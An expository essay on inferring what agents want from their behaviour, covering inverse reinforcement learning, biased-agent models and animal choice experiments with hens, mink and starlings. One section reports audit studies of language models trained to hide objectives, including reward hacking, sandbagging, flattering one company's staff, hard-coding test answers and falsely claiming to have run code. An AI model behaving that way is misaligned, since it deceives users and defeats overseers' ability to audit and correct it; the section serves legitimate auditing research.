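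If an agent faces a deadline, an observer can sometimes do without a second environment. Cao and colleagues extend earlier work by Kim and colleagues on such agents. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, so the observer can compare its behaviour at different times to separate immediate rewards from later ones. A bird that must stop feeding at nightfall might be a suitable subject. The observer still has to know how much the bird values its position at nightfall, and to assume that its tastes stay the same all day.

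### When the model is slightly wrong

All these results assume that the observer has the right model of how wants produce behaviour, but in practice the model will always be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred wants.

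*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a general condition under which a wrong model is still good enough. Let *f* be the observer's model and *g* the way the creature really works, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. Suppose the model would give good enough results if it were true. It still does so for the real creature if and only if *g* is the same as making some harmless change to the creature's rewards and then applying *f*. The real creature must therefore behave exactly as the model predicts for a creature with nearly the same wants.

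Suppose a fox always treats a walk as 1% worse than it is. It behaves exactly like an unbiased fox that dislikes walking 1% more, so an observer who overlooks the bias will be only slightly wrong about its preferences. But a fox that panics in the dark and picks its worst option behaves like a calm fox that wants the opposite in the dark, so an observer who overlooks the panic will infer the opposite of what it wants.

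The 2022 paper treats two reward functions as close enough if the same policies are best under both or, more strictly, if both rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rankings are identical. Skalse and Abate could then study how much error in the rewards can result from a given error in the model.

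If the observer is wrong about how noisy the creature's choices are, the error is harmless, because it scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, the inferred rewards are not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true ones, which is already a very large distance.

Consider a salmon that loses 899 by swimming upstream and then gains 1,000 by spawning in the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 899 = 1, so the salmon slightly prefers to go. Suppose an observer knows that spawning is worth 1,000 but believes the discount factor is 0.91. To explain the same slight preference, she must conclude that the salmon loses 909 by swimming. If someone later uses her figure with the correct discount factor, the trip will seem worth −9, and a kind helper might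 try to prevent it.

The same calculation applies if 0.9 is the salmon's chance of reaching the spawning ground and the observer thinks it is 0.91. Skalse and Abate proved that there is no guarantee in that case either, so a tiny error about the effects of the creature's actions can be as serious as one about its patience.

These are worst cases, and they depend on large rewards that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid some of them by restricting which reward functions it considers, as long as the true one is not excluded. The problem also arises outside contrived examples, because animals that migrate or raise young accept large losses for large benefits later. Experiments are needed to find out how often a wrong model causes serious errors in practice.

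A third result concerns errors in the observed policy. In any model where slightly different preferences produce only slightly different behaviour, almost opposite reward functions can lead to almost identical policies. Suppose a fox finds the left path better than the right one by 0.001. It will take the left path 50.025% of the time, or 49.975% if it has the opposite preference. An observer would need about 16 million observations to tell the two preferences apart with reasonable confidence.

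Mistaking one for the other would do this fox almost no harm, because it hardly cares which path it takes. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts this as a complete error, which makes the result seem less alarming. It is more worrying if the fox's behaviour looks indifferent only because large rewards happen to cancel out, because they might no longer do so if a helper moved the fox somewhere else.

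Someone who asks a creature to compare outcomes still needs an accurate model of how it compares them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies people's comparisons between short clips of behaviour. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. That would be the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the clip with the better decisions, which would be the second.

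"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that if people compare clips of behavior by the quality of the decisions in them, an unlimited number of comparisons will reveal a reward function that recommends the same best policies as the true one. If people instead compare clips by total reward, even unlimited comparisons can fail to reveal such a function, for example when each clip lasts only one step. The assumption that people judge the quality of decisions also predicted real people's choices better. An interpreter who did not know how another species made such comparisons could misread its answers, no matter how many it gave.

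### Creatures that change their minds

Most of this work assumes *exponential discounting*, in which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that humans and other animals are closer to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *t* steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + *kt*) for some constant *k*. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with gym membership.

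Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With *k* = 1, the weights for the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. But once at the gym, the person values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

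People with these wants may behave in three ways. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, so he buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* person buys it intending to exercise, and then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* person predicts that he would go home, so he doesn't buy it. An observer of an unfamiliar species would have to know which of these descriptions fits its members.

Even knowing that someone is naive and exactly how he discounts the future would not be enough to identify his rewards. Suppose he buys a gym membership and doesn't use it. The rewards above explain this, but so does a different set in which buying has a reward of 1, exercising −1, and both the benefits and going home 0. Under both sets, he values buying at 1 more than going home and, once at the gym, values exercising at 1 less than going home, so he behaves the same way, including how often he makes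 exceptions.

He needs different help under each account. On the first, he wants to be fit but keeps putting it off, and with a steady discount factor of 0.9 his best plan is to buy the membership and exercise. On the second, he likes buying memberships and has no interest in fitness, so his best plan is to buy one and go home. Skalse and Abate proved that the same ambiguity exists in almost every environment where the agent's task must eventually end. It arises whenever a helper gives the next step a different weight from the one the agent gives it, as a helper does when correcting for someone's impatience. Unlimited data from that environment will not remove it.

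A second environment could help here too. If the gym had no equipment and the person knew it, he would join only if he liked buying memberships. An observer could similarly offer useless twigs to a bird that gathers twigs and never builds a nest, but would first have to decide whether the bird understood that they were useless.

### Predictions that hold anyway

An observer may not need to know every reward to make good predictions. Rolland and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments is enough to predict behaviour in a third if observing the third would reveal nothing more about the rewards. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. Because the agent can't affect the wind, no amount of observation can determine its rewards. But after observing four agents in different winds, the researchers could work out the best behaviour in winds they had not observed.

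They got a similar result with a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies unpredictably. After observing the company at two levels of variability, they could not determine its rewards, but they could predict its behaviour at a third, much higher level. They could also determine the rewards once they assumed that these depended only on sales, capital and investment, which reduced 8,000 unknown rewards to three. An economist can reasonably assume this about a company, but nobody could list what matters to an unfamiliar animal with the same confidence.

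A prediction about the effect of a change is likely to hold when the change only adds a known amount to one reward. Suppose someone sweetens the water, and the observer knows that this makes drinking worth exactly 1 more to the fox. All three accounts in the table, including the trivial estimate, then predict that the fox will walk to the stream 93% of the time. They disagreed about the dry stream because that changed what walking leads to. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that important classes of predictions likewise don't depend on which account is used.

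Large-scale applications can also succeed without proof that they have found the true rewards. The survey reports that Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Its designers are travellers themselves and could guess that people care about traffic, distance, hills and scenery.

Correct predictions don't settle how to treat the creature. Suppose a keeper pipes water into the fox's den to save it the walk. If leaving the stream is neutral, the fox dislikes the walk and will be better off. If leaving is unpleasant, the fox enjoys the walk and will lose that enjoyment, which made up nearly half of the trip's value to it.

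## Tests on agents whose goals are known

Nobody can check a guess about what a fox wants, because there is no separate record of its preferences. A researcher can get round this by building an agent with a known goal and asking an observer who has not seen the goal to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that they studied simulated people for this reason. They could have asked volunteers to act and then report what they had wanted, but to trust the answers, the researchers would have needed to know already which biases affect self-reports.

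### Listing the possible mistakes in advance

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for false beliefs and temptation when it infers what someone wants. Its subject walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. In one episode, he takes the shortest route toward the cafe but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way, even though the other donut shop was nearer to where he started. He may have set out for the cafe and given in to a temptation he didn't foresee. He may not have known about the nearer donut shop, or he may like the second one better. The program calculates how likely each combination of wants, beliefs and impatience is to produce this walk.

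In another test, the subject ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by a long route that avoided the donut shop. The program put the probability that he preferred the cafe at 59%. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that he preferred donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as random error.

Evans and colleagues had no true answer to compare this with, so they asked 50 people, and 54% thought he preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. At best, the comparison shows that the program interprets the walks roughly as people do, and an interpreter of another species would have no such panel to consult. When asked to explain single walks in their own words, few people gave a reason missing from the program's list, but humans had also written that list.

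In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who overlook some of what is on the road. They gave each driver different habits of attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars, so they had true answers to check their program's estimates against. They gave the program the drivers' goals, and it inferred the habits from 125 short drives per driver. Its estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars, because a driver who risks a serious crash tends to pay attention whatever her habits are. They then put 215 simulated drivers into ten recorded scenes of real traffic. About 12 minutes of driving was enough for the program to recover three other habits of attention, all concerning how nearby vehicles were moving.

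The researchers also tested the usual method, which assumes that drivers see everything, on a driver who tended to overlook ice. The method could account for her driving over ice only as a liking for ice or as random error. The driver it inferred was too erratic, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and mostly avoided one of the two patches that the real driver crossed about equally often. These mismatches showed that the model was wrong. They probably arose in part because the researchers let the method adjust only a few numbers. The fox's observer could adjust the reward for every action in every situation, so a wrong model fitted the fox's behavior perfectly.

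The program of Banerjee and colleagues required the drivers' goals and a list of habits they might have. An observer who didn't know the goals would face the ant problem again, unable to tell whether a driver had not noticed the ice or did not mind it.

### Learning the mistakes from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn an agent's biases without being given a list of them. To show why this would be useful, it describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who attributed this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

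The agents moved around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was perfectly rational, and five had biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version, for a total of 12 agents. The observer received an agent's complete policy in 8,000 different mazes, far more than any animal could supply. A neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, modeled the agent's planner. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by having a perfect planner pursue them and measuring how much of the best possible true reward it collected.

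The researchers knew from the impossibility theorem that they needed assumptions, so they assumed that an agent plans the same way in every maze. An agent could fit this assumption and still want the opposite of what it seems to want, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards in 7,000 of the mazes or that the agent is close to rational. They built in the assumption of near-rationality by first training the network to imitate a rational agent.

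| What the observer assumed | True reward collected, average of 12 agents | Moves of the rational agent predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| It plans the same way everywhere, and most of its rewards are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| It plans the same way everywhere and is close to rational | 86.4% | 63.6% |
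| It plans the same way everywhere | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The observer in the last row predicted the agent's moves best but learned almost nothing about the agent's goals. Its predictions held in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, so it had not just memorised the old routes. It had found a planner and a set of rewards that together predicted the moves well, but the rewards were of no use to a different planner.

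Adding the assumption that the agent is close to rational raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%. This is good evidence for the hopeful view, at least in a world this small, because the assumption takes one sentence to state, it was only roughly true of most of the agents, and the data could correct it. Assuming perfect rationality without correction gave 67.0%, so learning from the data added about 19 points.

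Nearly all of those 19 points came from the noisy agents. For agents with a systematic bias and no noise, learning the planner was hardly better than assuming perfect rationality. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because these agents usually ended up at the best square, so an observer who assumed rationality could still identify it. The test is therefore weaker evidence about learning systematic biases than its design suggests. The networks also planned less well than an exact calculation. With the rational agent, the exact calculation collected 98.1% of the reward, while the networks that had learned its planner collected 87–89%. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need some knowledge of human biases as well as data.

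Later work removed much of that clumsiness. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes a network that learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples in which the rewards are known. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, it scored close to the maximum with every kind of agent. It could also learn from very strange behaviour, as in a test where a simulated robot arm had to reach a target but the demonstrations showed it circling a point on the opposite side of its workspace. On a scale where 0 means that the arm is no closer to the target than at the start and 1 means that it is at the target, an arm trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.93, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the true rewards.

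Such a network can infer an agent's preferences even from misleading behaviour, provided that the behaviour is always misleading in the same way. But the network learned to do this from 1,280 tasks with known rewards, each with rewards for 10,000 sample situations. With 80 tasks and 100 situations each, the score fell to 0.50. The behaviour to be interpreted must also be of the same kind as the behaviour in the examples. Using the method on crows would therefore require many cases in which somebody already knew what a crow wanted.

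### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational agent is often easier to interpret than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows how the agent goes wrong. In one of their simulations, a driver has to change lanes and may care a lot or a little about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars in either case, so her driving reveals nothing about her goal. A driver who plans three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake, but only if she cares enough about speed. There were four possible goals, so a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. The observer did about as well as that with the far-sighted driver, and about as well as someone who gave the true goal a probability of 50% with the short-sighted driver.

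They also tested eight kinds of bias in 20 small random worlds, with 64 possible goals in each. Given enough data, seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made the goal easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Optimism helped most. In a similar world with icy squares and holes, a rational agent beside a hole steps away from it whichever of two prizes is bigger. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the bigger prize, so the observer can tell which prize is bigger.

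These results depend on the observer having the right model of the bias. An observer that assumed a biased agent was noisily rational could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted agent may settle for a small prize because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a large one. An observer that thinks the agent saw both will conclude that the agent doesn't value the large prize much more than the small one.

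In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias an agent had but misjudged its strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of an observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted but was wrong about how. So a rough description of a creature's biases may be enough, though someone has to supply it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how quickly the inferred goal improves as the model of the human becomes more accurate. Like Skalse and Abate, they proved that a tiny error in the model can make the inferred goal badly wrong, but their example requires an agent whose oddities occur at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. They also proved that the average error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the model, under a condition that excludes, for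 instance, someone who switches from chocolate to vanilla as they come to like chocolate more. Both proofs assume that the correct model would identify the goal.

They then tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Players made too little allowance for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were expert pilots would misplace the pad. The researchers gradually made the observer's model closer to how these people flew. As they did, the error in the pad's inferred position shrank, and they saw no sign that a small mistake in the model led to a large mistake in the inferred goal.

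Hong and colleagues could improve the model because they had recorded flights towards pads whose positions they knew. They also assumed that the players wanted to land. This is a safe assumption about volunteers in a laboratory, but it reduced the observer's problem to finding a single number. In Chan and colleagues' random worlds, six yes-or-no answers would have been enough to pick out the right goal from the 64. The researchers had already decided what else the agent might care about, where one action ended and the next began, and which situations counted as the same.

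A programmer had also written a separate reward function and planner for each simulated agent, so the observer had a correct answer to find. Armstrong doubts that brains separate the two so clearly.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting very large amounts of text. It may be the closest thing to a foreign mind whose goals are known, because one group of researchers can train a hidden tendency into it and ask another group to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the secret aim of exploiting flaws in the way its trainers scored it, then trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated the model discovered the aim.

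They contrast this with a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Investigators could not identify these models from their inputs and outputs alone. They had to tell whether a model was unable to do a task or unwilling to, and the ant that stays on the floor presents the same difficulty.

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. They made 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or withholding information from users who might harm animals. Half the targets learned their behaviour from example conversations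 and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each target not to reveal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. After questioning a target, the investigator made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful addition was a second language model that wrote many varied pieces of plain text for the target to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. When the investigator could write such texts itself but had no helper, it did no better than with chat alone and usually didn't try writing them.

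Having the target write the user's side of a conversation also helped. One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. Investigators who only chatted with it rarely noticed. When asked to write the user's side, the target wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 when the target had received the weaker training.

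Five tools that let the investigator read or alter a target's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned from documents and received the weaker training, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on targets with the stronger training. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

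Some tools helped much more with particular targets than they did on average. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs using chat, but in 14 using a tool that describes internal activity in words. Another target cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool labelled its internal activity as concerning the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another tool pushed a target's internal activity towards honesty. Targets then often admitted to faults they did not have, the investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

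Armstrong expected labels on the parts of a mind to make it easier to interpret. These investigators, though, had labels in plain English and still often failed to think of the right explanation. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a stronger investigator would probably do better. But ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that developed naturally.

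The investigator also had much in common with its targets. Both had learned from human writing, every hidden behaviour has a short English description, and another Claude model wrote the conversations used to train half the targets. An investigator from a different species would have none of these advantages, and nobody has measured how much of the 58.0% depends on them.

These tests also fall short of interpreting preferences, because most of the 14 items are behaviours rather than wants. An investigator who reports that a model flatters its users gets full marks for describing part of its policy, without having to say whether the model wants people to be happy, wants their approval or wants nothing.

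*IR³* (2026) describes a method for producing a reward function for a language model. The method compares the model's replies before and after a round of training and applies the equation for noisy rationality to the change in their probabilities. A reply that became twice as likely therefore gets a reward about 0.69 higher than one whose probability stayed the same. For any change in probabilities, some reward function of this kind will fit, so a good fit is no evidence that the function describes the model's goals.

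### Testing a suspicion

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect it is hiding, but let the training change only a small part of the model's adjustable numbers. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. The test can't distinguish the two if the training can change so many numbers that any model learns the behaviour, or so few that none does.

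In their first test, five models each had a bad habit that appeared only when their instructions said that nobody would review their replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten established methods for eliciting such habits, and none could distinguish these models from similar ones without the habit. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished the two models in all five pairs. When the researchers tested each model on all five habits without using the comparison models, four of the five readily learned their own habit and not the others. The fifth model's habit was leaving tasks unfinished, which no model learned well.

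The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* targets from the model they came from, although the researchers had chosen targets whose behaviour was already fairly clear. The training examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the target that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing a company's internal safety checks and urging rapid release of powerful models.

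Kane and colleagues then tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a great many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes produces false claims of having run code. The same search found no prompts that led to angry replies to users or recommendations of hard drugs. When training could change only 5% of the numbers, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, and the other two behaviours reached 0%. The answer is less certain here than in the planted cases, because a search that finds no angry replies does not prove that the model would never give one.

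The researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, where the investigator does not know what to look for. The investigator needs only a rough idea of the hidden behaviour, but needs it before writing any examples. Lying about code and favouring one company's staff are faults that people know from other people. But if a creature cared about something no human has thought of, an investigator would not know what examples to write.

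## Choice experiments with animals

For more than fifty years, researchers have given animals choices to find out what they want, and the results have sometimes contradicted what people expected. In 1965, a British government committee under Professor Rogers Brambell reported on the welfare of farm animals. It advised farmers against using fine hexagonal wire, sold as chicken wire, for the floors of hens' cages. The committee members preferred a heavier mesh because they thought the fine wire must be uncomfortable to stand on. In 1973, B. O. Hughes and A. J. Black gave hens a choice of floors, and the hens preferred the fine wire.

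The committee had followed something like Lewis's principle of charity by asking what its members would want in the hens' place. But a hen's foot is not much like a human one, and thin wires set close together may support it at more points. Hughes and Black assumed that a hen can feel the difference between floors and will go to the one that feels better. These assumptions are weaker than the committee's because they leave open which floor feels better, so the hens' behaviour could settle it.

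### Hens, cages and runs

The zoologist Marian Dawkins asked whether hens mind living in battery cages, the small wire cages in which many egg farms kept them. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Dawkins reports that hens with continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen showed no preference. This surprised Dawkins, who suggested that the hens may not have seen much difference between the two. Both were indoors, and the main differences were the pen's larger size and the wood shavings on its floor.

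When an animal divides its time evenly between two places, its preference is hard to interpret. A hen that spends half the day in each place may not care where it is, or it may want both places for different things. Researchers in Copenhagen let mink choose between wire and solid floors, and the mink spent equal time on each. The Independent's *Fur coats come in from the cold* quotes Professor Elnif, a Danish expert on farmed mink, who therefore saw no evidence that mink would prefer a solid floor. But a mink that liked to sleep on a solid floor and leave its droppings on a wire one might divide its time in the same way.

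When Dawkins offered an outdoor run instead of the pen, the hens clearly preferred it to the cage, but those from battery cages did so only after they had got used to the run. An observer who recorded only those hens' earliest choices might have concluded that they preferred cages.

Most people would give more weight to the later choices, which assumes that the hens had wanted something like the run all along but had not known what it offered. The hens might instead have acquired a taste for the run by using it. The difference matters to a farmer whose caged hens have never been outside. Those hens are missing something they already want if Dawkins's hens were only ignorant at first, but they may not want a run yet if Dawkins's hens acquired the taste.

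Dawkins also tried to find out how much the hens wanted the run by offering it as an alternative to food and to the company of other hens. Later experiments compared preferences for flooring and space. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978), Dawkins reports that hens preferred a large cage to a small one and grass to wire, but chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981), hens seeking litter, the loose material in which they scratch and bathe, entered cages so small that they could hardly turn round.

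Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, got the opposite ranking, with hens giving litter a lower priority than a larger cage. They used operant conditioning, in which an animal has to work for what it gets, for example by pecking a key.

Both results could be right. Whether litter matters more to a hen than space must depend on how much of each is on offer, just as people's choice between money and holidays does. A hen may also choose a cage based on what it wants to do in the next few minutes, but work for what it wants all day. Hunger also affects the choice. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, a review of ways to assess animal suffering, describes a test by Dawkins in which hens normally chose a littered cage without food over a wire cage with food, but chose the wire cage if they had gone without food.

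### What a mink will pay

A choice between two cages shows which one an animal prefers, but not how strongly. Researchers can measure the strength of a preference by making each option progressively harder to reach. Farmed American mink were a good subject because people disagreed about their welfare. In the wild, mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long, use several nests and dive for prey. On farms, they lived in wire cages about 90 centimetres long with a nest box. Opponents of fur farming thought this must frustrate them, while defenders pointed out that farmed mink were healthy and bred well. The British government's advisers on farm animals had suggested that mink might like to swim. Elnif doubted this, telling The Independent that a mink cannot see more than 30 centimetres under water and dives for perhaps ten seconds at a time.

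Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested the preferences of eight male and eight female farm-raised mink. According to their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each animal lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven other compartments. Six of these each offered something different: a pool 1.5 metres long and 20 centimetres deep, a platform at the top of a two-metre tunnel, a second nest with hay, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, or new objects every day, such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how hard the mink would push just for more room. The researchers weighted the entrance doors at one of six levels, from nothing to 1.25 kilograms, for a week at a time.

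They then calculated four measures of value from economics, treating the weight of the door as the price. In an invented example, a mink visits the pool 20 times a day when the door weighs 0.5 kilograms and 16 times when it weighs 1 kilogram, while its visits to the toys fall from 20 to 5. *Price elasticity* is the slope of a graph of the logarithm of visits against the logarithm of price. It is about −0.3 for the pool and −2 for the toys, so the mink cuts back much less on the pool. *Total expenditure* is door weight times visits, which comes to 16 a day for the pool and 5 for the toys when the doors weigh 1 kilogram. The *reservation price* is the heaviest door the mink will push at all. *Consumer surplus* is the most weight the mink would have pushed for each visit minus the weight it did push, added up over all visits. A mink that would push 1.25 kilograms for its first swim of the day,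 0.75 for its second and 0.25 for its third gets a surplus of 2.25 when the door has no weight on it.

The pool came first on all four measures. This is somewhat reassuring after the conflicting results with hens, but all four measures come from the same record of pushes at the same doors and share any fault in it. For example, a mink has to push a door each time it enters, so it does this once for a nest in which it sleeps all day and many times for a pool in which it takes short swims. Total expenditure will then favour the pool even if the mink values the nest just as much. The pool also came first on reservation price, which does not have this fault.

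Mason and colleagues also measured cortisol, a hormone that animals release under stress, in the urine of 14 of the mink. They shut these mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours, and on another occasion withheld their food. Cortisol rose by 34% when the mink lost the pool and by 50% when they lost their food, but did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment.

The researchers called the cortisol increases after losing the pool and losing food indistinguishable. But they report a test statistic of 2.47 for the difference and treat 2.45 as significant a few lines later, so one of the figures may be a misprint. In any case, fourteen animals are too few to show that the two increases are equal. Cortisol also helps to fuel activity, and the mink that became most active without the pool had the largest increases. Part of the rise may reflect exertion rather than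 distress, although exertion spent looking for the pool would presumably also show that the mink wanted it.

Mason and colleagues concluded that farm cages frustrate mink, particularly by preventing them from swimming. *Nature*'s one-line summary of the paper was that mink "miss having water to romp about in". But the mink in the experiment had lost a pool they knew, whereas mink on farms have never had one. The experimental mink had also grown up in farm cages, after more than seventy generations in captivity, and still took to the water, which is good evidence that other farm mink would use a pool if they had one. It is weaker evidence that those mink feel the lack of one now. Dawkins's hens, for the same reason, could not show whether a hen that has never been outside already wants to go there.

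### What these tests take for granted

In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough openly state one of their assumptions: feelings motivate human behaviour, and if animals are similar, measuring what they prefer will reveal what gives them pleasure.

Experiments that infer an animal's preferences from its choices, and from the effort or other sacrifices it makes for each option, need at least four assumptions. The animal has to understand what each option offers. Its choice has to reflect something more lasting than its state at that moment. The sacrifices it makes for different options have to be comparable. It also has to want what it chooses, and not be making a systematic mistake.

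Researchers can do a good deal to make most of these assumptions true. They can let the animal try the options for longer, feed it before the test, or compare its choices when it must do or give up different things to get an option. *Shedding a light on dustbathing preferences* (2026) describes a typical modern design. Hens could bathe in sand or peat under dim or bright light, and had three days to get used to the compartments before four days of observation. The researchers also varied where each compartment stood, so that a liking for one corner would not be mistaken for a liking for peat.

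It is harder to check that an animal wants what it chooses, because the obvious evidence is more of its choices. Researchers can partly check this by offering options whose value to the animal they already know. They usually use food, since they can safely assume that a hungry animal wants more of it and wants it sooner.

### Starlings that remember being hungry

In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004), Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik trained 12 wild-caught starlings to peck at two coloured keys for food. The birds always used one key when they were hungry and the other when they had recently eaten. Both keys gave identical rewards the same number of times. When offered both keys together, the birds preferred the one they had learned about while hungry.

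Marsh and colleagues suggest that a starling values a source of food by how much good it did at the time. A meal does more good to a hungry bird than to a full one, so the bird remembers the key that gave it food when it was hungry as the better one. An observer who did not know what the keys delivered would probably conclude, wrongly, that this key gave better food.

When two keys give identical rewards, starlings lose nothing by preferring the one they learned about when hungrier. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik extended the experiment to keys with different delays, and found that the birds could prefer that key even when it made them wait longer. The preference appeared whether or not the birds were hungry during the test, so feeding them beforehand would not have removed it. An observer would have needed to know each bird's history to explain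 its choice.

In other cases, an apparent mistake disappears when experimenters control the animals' hunger. Economists call a preference irrational if adding a third, worse option changes someone's choice between the first two. People do this, and some researchers had reported that animals do too. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that the extra option had affected the animals' hunger, because experimenters can describe options to people but have to let animals learn about them by eating.

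The starlings chose between a large reward after a long delay and a small reward after a short one. If these were, for example, 5 units of food after 10 seconds and 2 units after 4, both would give half a unit per second of waiting. But the birds also waited 60 seconds between trials. With that time included, the large reward gives 5/70 of a unit per second and the small one 2/64, less than half as much. The worse options, or decoys, differed in the same way, so birds that trained with one decoy ate more than birds that trained with the other.

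The researchers first left out the decoys and fed the birds the extra food that each would have supplied. Birds that ate less more strongly preferred the large reward. When the researchers used real decoys without correcting for food, the same pattern appeared, although it fell just short of statistical significance. When they evened out the birds' food intake, they detected no effect of the decoys. Each group that trained with decoys had only six birds, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. But the experiment shows how an observer can mistake a change in hunger for a flaw in reasoning, and the researchers measured out the birds' food instead of relying on an assumption about their state.

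### Pigeons that prefer the poorer gamble

Some mistakes remain even after every correction of this kind. Zentall and Stagner (2010), in *Maladaptive choice behaviour by pigeons*, gave pigeons a choice between a guaranteed three pellets of food and a gamble. One time in five, the gamble led to a signal and then ten pellets, and the other four times it led to a different signal and no food. The gamble averaged two pellets, but the pigeons chose it 86% of the time.

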